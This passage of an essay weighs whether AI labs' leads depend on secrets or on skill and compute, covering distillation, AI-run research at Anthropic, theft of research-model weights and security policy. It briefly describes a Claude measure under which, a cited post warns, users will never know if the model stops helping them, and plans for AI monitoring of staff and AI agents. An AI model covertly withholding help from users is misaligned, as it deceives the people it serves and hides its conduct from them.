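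Some of Shah's other objections stand. Later models may be better trained for the tests, and reasoning models shift some of their compute from training to use, which the method does not count. The method also leaves out closed models whose compute nobody can estimate well. If o1 reached Grok 3's level first and with less compute, as the author thinks plausible, the compute needed to reach that level fell more slowly than the calculation suggests. Even so, Shah agreed that threefold a year was too low. He forecast that the compute needed for one score would fall about 13-fold over the next year, not far from the author's figure of 20.

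The estimate includes any gains later developers made by training on earlier models' answers. It therefore measures how soon a capability spreads, and a capability can spread much sooner than the techniques behind it.

### Why speed does not reveal the cause

A technique can stop being exclusive in several ways, and outsiders see only whichever happens first. Suppose a rival catches up after three months. It may have stolen a technique it would otherwise have needed two years to find, found the technique independently, read about it in a third company's paper, or matched the capability through distillation without learning the technique. The lag is the same in every case, but better security would have extended the lead only if the technique was stolen, to as much as two years.

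Release dates can sometimes show that a rival didn't catch up simply by copying a newly released model. Epoch AI notes that a rival that learned everything about a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a training run. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, only 52 days after Fable 5.1 reached the same level on Raschka's index. If K3.1 Pro's main training run took close to three months, Moonshot had settled most of its techniques before Fable 5.1 came out. Moonshot could still have used Claude's answers in the last stages of training, or stolen something earlier.

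A model that outsiders cannot query would offer a cleaner test, because nobody can distill it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview came close. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organizations access, because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had similarly strong abilities about five months later. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, probably could not have learned this from Mythos Preview's answers. But it could have learned from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored almost as high on cybersecurity and went on general sale in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

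## Whether AI-run research makes know-how copyable

At Anthropic, AI agents now write most of the code and run many of the experiments. Whatever skill the agents have exists as files that a thief could copy: their weights, instructions and work records. This is an exception to the know-how view's assumption that skill belongs to people and teams, which a thief cannot copy.

### How much of Anthropic's research Claude does

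In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June. A typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this figure overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that the increase still means researchers' effective output more than doubled, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but others at METR disagree.

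Claude also does some of the troubleshooting that used to depend on an engineer's experience. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a little text about the incident and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates the work would normally have taken two to three days.

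Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, includes an index of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. Claude "led" about 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Leading means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. Claude also produced these ratings, so they depend on a model's judgment of its own role.

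### METR's estimate of the speedup

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the supporting figures, which come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index.

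| Calculation | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9x (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| With models from all developers | 1.4x |

The last figure may be lower because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Working without human help, AI had not yet made highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

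If the estimate is right, researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Techniques are only one source of growth in effective compute, so doubling the overall pace through techniques alone requires them to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra's formula for progress in techniques resembles Tadepalli's but gives labor and research compute equal weight:

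speed of progress in techniques ∝ √(research labor × research compute).

For progress to be two to three times as fast without extra compute, labor must be four to nine times as productive. Cotra guesses the current figure is about ten, because each further improvement is harder to find.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain from internal models, but people may overestimate how much AI helps them. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants typically thought AI tools made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. Before METR's assessment, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research wrote in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that he considered even a fourfold gain at Anthropic very unlikely.

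Faster research makes a short lead more valuable. Aschenbrenner claims that secrets could be worth as much as a tenfold larger cluster. At his figure of a threefold gain per year, a developer would need a lead of about two years to get that advantage. If techniques improve 2.5 times as fast, the yearly gain becomes 3^2.5, or about 15.6-fold, and a developer could gain a tenfold advantage in ten months. As before, this assumes that its rivals stand still, which is unlikely if they use AI for research too.

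### What Anthropic removed from the assessment

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material included intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The report quotes Anthropic as saying that it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

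Such material describes results, not methods, so nobody could train a model from it. But a rival that knew which stage of training was improving fastest, and what was holding Anthropic back, could move its researchers and chips accordingly. The bomb designers at Livermore could have learned something similar from a supervisor's reaction. Anthropic evidently believes a few such facts are worth protecting, which fits the view that short secrets matter. How many months a rival would gain from them is unknown.

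METR's project also shows how easily people can pass on this kind of knowledge. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff learned it from interviews and data in less than three months, without having trained a frontier model at Anthropic.

Anthropic may also be cautious because a figure for its speedup has consequences under its own safety policy. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the company's public risk report in August described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

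### Stealing the researcher

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4's weights without the recipe would do little for China. In *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that he most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, just before an intelligence explosion, when AI systems would improve AI ever faster. Even a country that had been far behind could use copies of the model for its own research. He expected such a theft to erase any American lead, so that both countries would race ahead without the year or two he thought a reasonable margin for safety.

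Such a theft would remove one of the main obstacles to using stolen technology, the slow transfer of know-how between people. Chinese memory makers had to recruit engineers one at a time, and General Motors took decades to spread Toyota's habits through its factories. A thief with a research model could run as many equally skilled copies as its chips allowed. The stolen weights would also help develop the next model, much more than an ordinary model's weights would.

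However, the file would contain general research skill but little knowledge of the laboratory it came from, unless the developer had trained the model on its internal records. A stolen copy might be very good at diagnosing a crashed training run but be unable to explain why the victim's engineers changed a setting the month before. For that it would need the victim's documents, as a capable new employee would.

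A rival that stole the model would also need compute. Suppose a leader has ten times its rival's research compute and the same number of researchers, and its internal model makes those researchers ten times as productive. If the rival uses no AI, Cotra's formula implies that the leader's techniques improve √(10 × 10), or ten, times as fast as the rival's. If the rival steals the model and gets the same tenfold gain, the leader's techniques still improve √10, or about 3.2, times as fast. But the rival has fewer chips to run the agents on, so it might get only a threefold gain, and the leader's techniques would then improve about 5.8 times as fast.

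Aschenbrenner thought China might build larger clusters than the United States, so he did not expect a shortage of compute to protect the United States. By late 2026 China was still far behind in chips. If it catches up, a stolen research model will become much more dangerous to the American lead.

### Skill written down for agents

An AI agent starts a new task with what it learned in training and whatever text or files it can reach. A new colleague can pick up local habits by watching others, but someone who wants an agent to follow those habits usually has to write them down. That turns relational tacit knowledge, the kind people could have written down but hadn't, into text that a thief can copy.

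Anthropic's September index suggests that much of its model-development work leaves a written record. The company collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed. A thief with the same files and a comparable model could probably produce a similar account of how Anthropic builds its models.

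Logs also preserve mistakes, which published papers mostly omit. To test Claude's judgment, Anthropic reviewed recorded sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher took a wrong turn before getting back on track. A rival with the same records could avoid those mistakes or train its own model to recognize them.

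A thief would need agents to search these records, since Anthropic's own agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026 alone.

Working through agents may also weaken the unwritten skill that staff still have. One Anthropic employee said that work had run on a "gift economy of small favors", and that each question put to Claude was a lost chance to collaborate with a colleague. Another said that when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are only individual impressions, but if staff stop learning the details of their own systems, a rival will gain less by hiring them and more by copying the records.

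### Skill that anyone can rent

A rival can buy much of an agent's skill without stealing anything. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' skills relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

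One of those skills would directly help a thief. In the CORE-Bench benchmark, a model receives a published paper's code and data and must repeat the analysis to check the reported results. According to Anthropic, models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the benchmark fifteen months later. A thief with a stolen repository faces a similar task, although a frontier laboratory's code is larger and more closely tied to its own machines. CORE-Bench is weaker evidence about a leaked idea, since someone who has only the idea must write the code and choose the settings without a working example.

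A stolen research model is less valuable when the thief can rent skill from a public model. The next table continues the earlier example and assumes that a public model raises productivity fivefold.

| AI help available to the rival | Gain in its researchers' productivity | Leader's speed relative to the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1x | 10x |
| Stolen internal model, with few chips to run it | 3x | 5.8x |
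| Rented public model | 5x | 4.5x |
| Stolen internal model, with full benefit | 10x | 3.2x |

Stealing a better model gains a rival a factor of about 1.4 if it already rents a good one, and 3.2 if it has no AI at all. Renting can be more useful than stealing, because the seller supplies the chips that run the agents.

Public models should also reduce the value of other secrets. If every laboratory has agents that can test hundreds of small changes, rivals will rediscover unpublished improvements sooner, and engineers who are unusually good at making such changes work will give their employers less of an advantage.

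But laboratories do not sell everything they have. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the commentator Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies have stronger unreleased models and run their models with something like 10,000 times more compute than outsiders do. A laboratory may also limit the help it gives competitors. Willison drew attention to a post by Jonathon Ready about a measure in Claude Fable 5. In the title, Ready warns users that they will never know if the model stops helping them. Anthropic linked the measure to its models' ability to speed up their own development.

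### The judgment that people still supply

Agents do best when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI model and asks it to make the program faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. These figures depend on how inefficient the original program is, so they do not mean that Anthropic's real training runs became 52 times faster.

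Agents have also run a whole research project. Anthropic asked them how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The agents recovered 97 percent of the performance lost by using the weak supervisor instead of correct answers, while two human researchers recovered about 23 percent in a week. The agents worked 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The method the agents found also did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models, so even with cheap agents, labs still need expensive tests at scale.

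Choosing what to do next remains harder for them. At the 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, another copy of Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64 percent of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. If those rates held generally and a fraction f of a researcher's choices were wrong turns, the model would do better in

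0.64f + 0.20(1 − f)

of all cases. This exceeds one-half only when f is above 0.68, so the model would make the better choice more often than not only if more than two-thirds of the researcher's choices were poor.

Even a small share of human work can limit the whole process. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR nevertheless found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic refers to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If people must do a fraction h of the work at their old speed and agents do the rest s times as fast, then

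overall speedup = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s).

If people do a fifth of the work and agents do the rest 50 times as fast, the overall speedup is 4.6, and the human part takes up about 93 percent of the remaining time. If a thief had equally good agents but less experienced people, who took twice as long to choose experiments and judge results, its speedup would be only 2.4, about half the laboratory's, even though it had copied four-fifths of the laboratory's work.

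## What each view implies for security policy

A laboratory has limited money and staff time for security, so it has to decide which losses would hurt it most. If its lead rests on a few secrets, it should share them with as few people as possible. It would vet those people, divide the work so that each person sees only what their job requires (compartmentalization), and move its most sensitive research into secure buildings. It might also need a government's help, since some of the thieves work for states.

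If a lab's lead depends on skill and compute, the lab should worry more about losing staff than about staff revealing ideas in casual conversation. Its government should admit talented foreigners and keep advanced chips from rivals. Security spending should protect weights before ideas, because a thief can use stolen weights immediately, and the weights of a model that can do research contain skill that only people used to have.

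| Decision | If secrets carry the lead | If skill and compute carry it |
|---|---|---|
| What to protect first | New techniques and test results | Weights, especially of research models |
| Sharing inside the company | Only with those who need to know | Wide, so that teams learn from each other |
| Foreign researchers | Vet closely and exclude some | Recruit and keep |
| Chip export controls | Useful but secondary | The main policy |

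The two programs conflict most over sharing and hiring. Hugging Face's engineers found the fault in SmolLM3 by comparing it with an older model and checking how they had split each one across chips. If separate teams had kept those facts from each other, the search might have taken much longer.

### Aschenbrenner's program

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wants laboratories to copy the habits of secretive trading firms immediately, and then to move to much stricter measures as foreign spies take more interest in AI:

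- Researchers would work in a SCIF, the kind of guarded, shielded facility where American officials handle classified material.
- Staff would need security clearances and would accept integrity tests, constant monitoring and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave".
- Data centers would have no connection to outside networks and would have protection like that of a secure military base. This would apply to the ones that serve users as well as the ones that train models.
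- Nobody could run code without approval from several people.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), or a similar body, would regularly try to break in.

He doesn't think companies can do this alone, because only a government can vet employees so intensively, threaten to imprison people who leak, and draw on the NSA's knowledge of how states attack. A security expert told him that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights of a human-level AI system if that were its top priority. The expert thought only something like a government project would reduce the chance below 10 percent. This is one unnamed person's estimate, and it concerns weights, which are easier to guard than ideas.

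Companies also lack the incentive to tighten security. A developer that accepts a 10 percent slowdown to do so may lose ground to an American competitor that does not, even if the country would be better off with both secure. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons. He adds that the government will eventually demand a crackdown anyway, and that a lab that has done nothing by then will slow down much more.

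### RAND's five security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection for algorithmic insights. Each level includes the measures of those below it and should stop the matching attacker on their five-level scale. They leave the choice of level to the company, which decides how valuable an insight is and who might want it, then looks up roughly what it would take to stop that attacker.

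| Level | Whom it should stop | Examples of what it adds | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection, private copies of AI systems for internal tests | Minimal |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Need-to-know sharing, encrypted devices, exit procedures for departing staff | Minimal |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Formal compartments, screening of new hires, monitoring of staff behavior, no personal devices for research | Noticeable |
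| 4 | Most state operations | Isolated networks, rooms shielded against radio signals, two-person access, travel rules, review of publications | Reshapes the company |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | Cleared staff, no remote work, separate suppliers for different compartments, living quarters on site | Security comes before convenience and uptime |

The burden on developers rises most sharply between levels 3 and 4. A company at level 3 would resemble a defense contractor. At level 4, its researchers could work remotely only from approved locations, would have to report certain relationships, and could not use AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere. Anthropic could adapt by running Claude inside its secure network, but a smaller developer that rents its coding assistant might have to give it up.

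At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this particularly hard for AI research, because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. Even with this restriction, they write only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the strongest attacks.

Protecting ideas disrupts work more than protecting weights to the same standard, because the company has to restrict conversations, documents and travel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore think a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it believes thieves are more likely to target the weights. Someone who thinks a lead depends on skill and compute would probably make the same choice.

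The experts RAND consulted agreed on the basics and on the danger from insiders, but they argued over measures that would harm productivity and company culture. Both sides accepted that strong attackers call for strict security and that it would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether protecting the insights was worth the expense. Most experts from the intelligence world considered soundproofing and shielded rooms essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they justified the cost.

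### Ninety percent speed

Aschenbrenner answers that doing research at 90 percent speed and keeping an edge is "clearly better" than having no edge because spies instantly stole everything. That is true, but he compares security with the worst possible theft, and a less extreme case would test the argument better.

Suppose that the leader's techniques improve threefold a year, and that a rival always has the techniques the leader had L months ago. If security slows the leader's research by a fraction s, then

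leader's advantage in technique = 3^((1 − s) × L / 12).

Let the lag be nine months without theft, and suppose that security prevents all theft but slows research by 10 percent.

| Effect of theft | Advantage without extra security | Advantage with it |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the lag from 9 months to 2 | 1.2x | 2.1x |
| Does not shorten the lag | 2.3x | 2.1x |

Security nearly doubles the advantage if theft would greatly shorten the lag, and reduces it slightly if theft would not. It increases the advantage if theft would shorten the lag by more than 10 percent, to below 8.1 months. That threshold does not depend on the threefold rate. Faster research, for instance by AI agents, increases both the gain from security in the first case and the loss in the second.

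The dispute over security is therefore largely about how much theft shortens the lag. Nobody knows the answer, but a laboratory can still work out how likely a damaging theft must be before security is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that theft cuts the lag from nine months to two. The average lag without security is 9 − 7p months, while security leaves the equivalent of 9(1 − s) months of research at full speed. Security therefore pays when

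p > 9s / 7.

| Slowdown from security | Advantage with security | Chance of damaging theft needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1x | 13% |
| 30% | 1.8x | 39% |
| 50% | 1.5x | 64% |

A 10 percent slowdown is worth accepting if the chance of a damaging theft is above 13 percent. Someone who thinks stolen techniques are probably of little use should therefore still accept it, unless they are at least 87 percent sure of that view. A 50 percent slowdown makes sense only for someone who thinks a damaging theft is more likely than not. These thresholds assume perfect protection. If security only halves the chance of theft, the threshold for a 10 percent slowdown rises from 13 to 23 percent.

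Nine months is also longer than most recent estimates of the gap between closed and open-weight models. If the lag is four months and theft would halve it, the threshold for a 10 percent slowdown is 20 percent.

The example also favors security by assuming that the rival only follows the leader. If the rival does its own research at the leader's original speed, a leader slowed by 10 percent loses 1.2 months of its lead every year. Starting nine months ahead, it would still take almost six years to fall to the two-month lead that theft would have left it with. With a 50 percent slowdown, that would take 14 months.

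### What laboratories have promised

Aschenbrenner's 10 percent is hypothetical, but Anthropic has begun to measure how much productivity it would actually lose to extreme security. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company built prototype environments with extreme security practices, but without the matching physical protections, and ran its own work in them. In its October 2026 update, it gave no figure for the loss but planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. In May, it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, by which time it thought powerful AI might exist.

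Developers' public commitments deal mainly with weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares 12 companies' policies, lists the security of model weights as a shared element. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that when Anthropic's models reach the threshold for automated research, the company commits to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap but does not promise to reach a particular level of security.

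One of those goals is to complete, by July 2027, a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements meant to protect "model weights, model training, etc." Protecting training could also cover techniques, but Anthropic describes the overall aim as preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models.

Another goal would protect ideas more directly. By January 2027, Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical development work and to use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by staff or other AI systems. This should make it harder for an insider to copy files unnoticed, as Linwei Ding did at Google for about a year. But the records would also be an excellent target, because they would gather much of the company's know-how in one place.

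The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that AI companies' safety frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that protection of the most advanced internal models, and of algorithmic secrets, has not kept up with what the models can do. Companies have good reason to keep the details of their defenses secret, so outsiders can judge their promises better than their actual protection.

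### American action on distillation

The United States government has paid more public attention to distillation than to stolen techniques. In July 2026 a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly training Kimi K3 on answers from Claude Fable 5, as Johnson (2026) reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of making distillation the core of their development strategy.

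The agencies advised American developers to look for suspicious patterns of use, share information with each other, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. But the agencies were careless with some of their evidence. They say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Both models came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek had released the original R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek might have used the two models for later versions of its own. The error is a reason to doubt the details of the accusation, though it does not disprove the accusation in general.

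Penalties have been slower to arrive. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List, which names organizations that American firms need a license to supply, over distillation. A bill introduced that month would have a federal standards agency write guidance against distillation, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). In November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass a separate bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Five days later, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another committee recommended sharing more information about threats and penalizing "illicit extraction".

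### Chips, weights and foreign researchers

Export controls on chips have gone much further. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centers. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau said the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around limits on shipping chips to China (BIS, 2026).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This limit is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips, little more than a third of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days to get a license. The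 rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for some American companies.

The same rule abolished the special export category for model weights. The previous administration created the category in January 2025, and four months later the current one announced that it would not enforce it. The government has therefore tightened controls on chips while removing one designed for weights. Trade-secret law still covers both weights and techniques, but prosecutors usually act only after a theft.

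This is close to the policy Anthropic has recommended. Its essay *2028* (May 2026) describes better algorithms as "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". The essay argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close by getting around chip controls and misusing American models. If the United States stopped both, it might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The essay does not include stolen training techniques among the reasons, although Amodei had warned of such theft a year earlier. Anthropic would benefit commercially from these policies, and the figure of 12 to 24 months is a hope, not based on a published calculation.

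The first reports give the argument some support. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai missed a November target for its next flagship model partly because American defenses against distillation had improved. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its foreign computing power. The sources are anonymous, and a company that is late has an incentive to blame somebody else. Z.ai also released a smaller model that month, which it says performs as well as models three or four times its size. Better technique may make up for some of what these companies have lost.

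Employers still appear to be mostly responsible for screening foreign researchers. U.S. export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But regulators would have to define which training methods are controlled before this "deemed export" rule could cover them.

Requiring clearances would have a larger effect, because the government generally grants them only to citizens. Suppose 40 percent of a laboratory's researchers could not get one. In Cotra's formula, progress is proportional to the square root of research labor, so techniques would improve at about 77 percent (√0.6) of the previous speed. This 23 percent loss would be more than twice the slowdown Aschenbrenner assumed. Some of the excluded researchers might also join a rival.

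Citizenship is also a crude test of loyalty. Of the two Los Alamos physicists who spied for the Soviet Union, Klaus Fuchs was a German refugee and Ted Hall was born in New York. A rule against foreigners would have stopped Fuchs but not Hall, and it would have excluded Enrico Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when his reactor first ran.

### Objections to secrecy

Many researchers object to stricter security on the grounds that progress depends on openness. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun got more of their speedup from published techniques than from their own ideas, and American developers learn from Chinese papers. Defenders of security can reply that the leading laboratories have already stopped publishing their best methods for commercial reasons, so stricter rules would keep little more from the public. That reply doesn't address the effect on the laboratories' own staff, who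 would learn less about each other's work if it were compartmentalized.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights should stay secret, but they point out that spreading a technique for better medical reasoning is very different from spreading one that makes weapons easier to build. A company that classified everything would face all the drawbacks of secrecy, and most of that secrecy would add little protection.

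Secrecy could also hinder safety research, because outsiders cannot check a company's claims without seeing its evidence. Anthropic removed much of the most informative material from METR's assessment because that material might help competitors. A company can partly solve this problem by letting vetted outsiders work inside it, though other researchers would still have to trust their conclusions. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators and planned to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support such access.

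Publishing safety methods while keeping capability methods secret is difficult because many techniques improve both safety and capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made models better behaved and also much more useful.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years would give the United States time to make very powerful AI safe, whereas a lead of one or two months would force it to race. If he is right, the difference between two months and eight matters more than the multipliers in the example suggest. But a longer lead helps only if the leader uses it to slow down, and competition among American laboratories gives each of them a reason not to.

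The strictest measures would also heavily restrict employees' private lives. At RAND's level 4, a company would have rules about foreign travel, personal relationships and social media, and at level 5 some staff might live on site. Defenders can point out that people in classified defense work already accept many such limits. But if Dean's estimate of how many employees have broad access is right, the restrictions could affect far more people than the few dozen Aschenbrenner has in mind.

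Secrecy can also hide misconduct. RAND includes whistleblower protection from level 2 upwards. An internal channel is little use to someone with a complaint about the company's leaders, so a laboratory with strict secrecy would also need an outside body, with cleared staff, that employees could safely report to.

### Measures that make sense on either view

Levels 1 and 2 add little burden and protect weights, code and records together. Much of level 3 does the same, particularly monitoring for unusual downloads and careful procedures for departing staff. If the slowdown is 10 percent or less, even someone who strongly doubts the value of stolen techniques should usually want these measures.

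On either view, the weights of research models and the records of experiments deserve stronger protection, because both contain know-how as well as secrets. Guarding them also doesn't require a company to control whom its employees talk to. It can keep the weights on isolated servers and limit how much of the records any person or AI agent can read at once.

Compartments do the least harm when they are small and temporary. A technique is most worth stealing before its owner announces it, and it may stay exclusive for only a few months. A laboratory could restrict its newest large-scale results to the people working on them, then share them with the rest of its staff once rivals have probably caught up.

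Good pay and working conditions also improve security, because an engineer who leaves takes both ideas and skill. Defenses against distillation help protect a lead even if no secrets leak. Chip controls may not prevent a single large training run, but they limit how many experiments a rival can run and how widely it can use a finished model, whether or not it has stolen the method.

Governments can help AI laboratories improve security without taking them over or slowing research much. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* proposes that intelligence agencies quickly tell developers which foreign operations are targeting them, and that one agency take the lead in supporting the industry. It also recommends voluntary guidelines and a center where companies can share warnings.

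Secure buildings, vetting programs and supplier checks take years to prepare. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies to begin now if they may need level 3 or higher within the next several years. A company that plans a shielded building can still decide not to move its researchers into it.

Laboratories could also test how much a theft would shorten a rival's lag. A laboratory could choose a recent technique and recruit three capable teams who know nothing about it. It would give one team a page of description, another the full code and records, and the third only the public announcement, then measure how long each took to reproduce the technique's gain. Repeating the test with a tenth of the compute would show how much the technique would help a rival that is short of chips.
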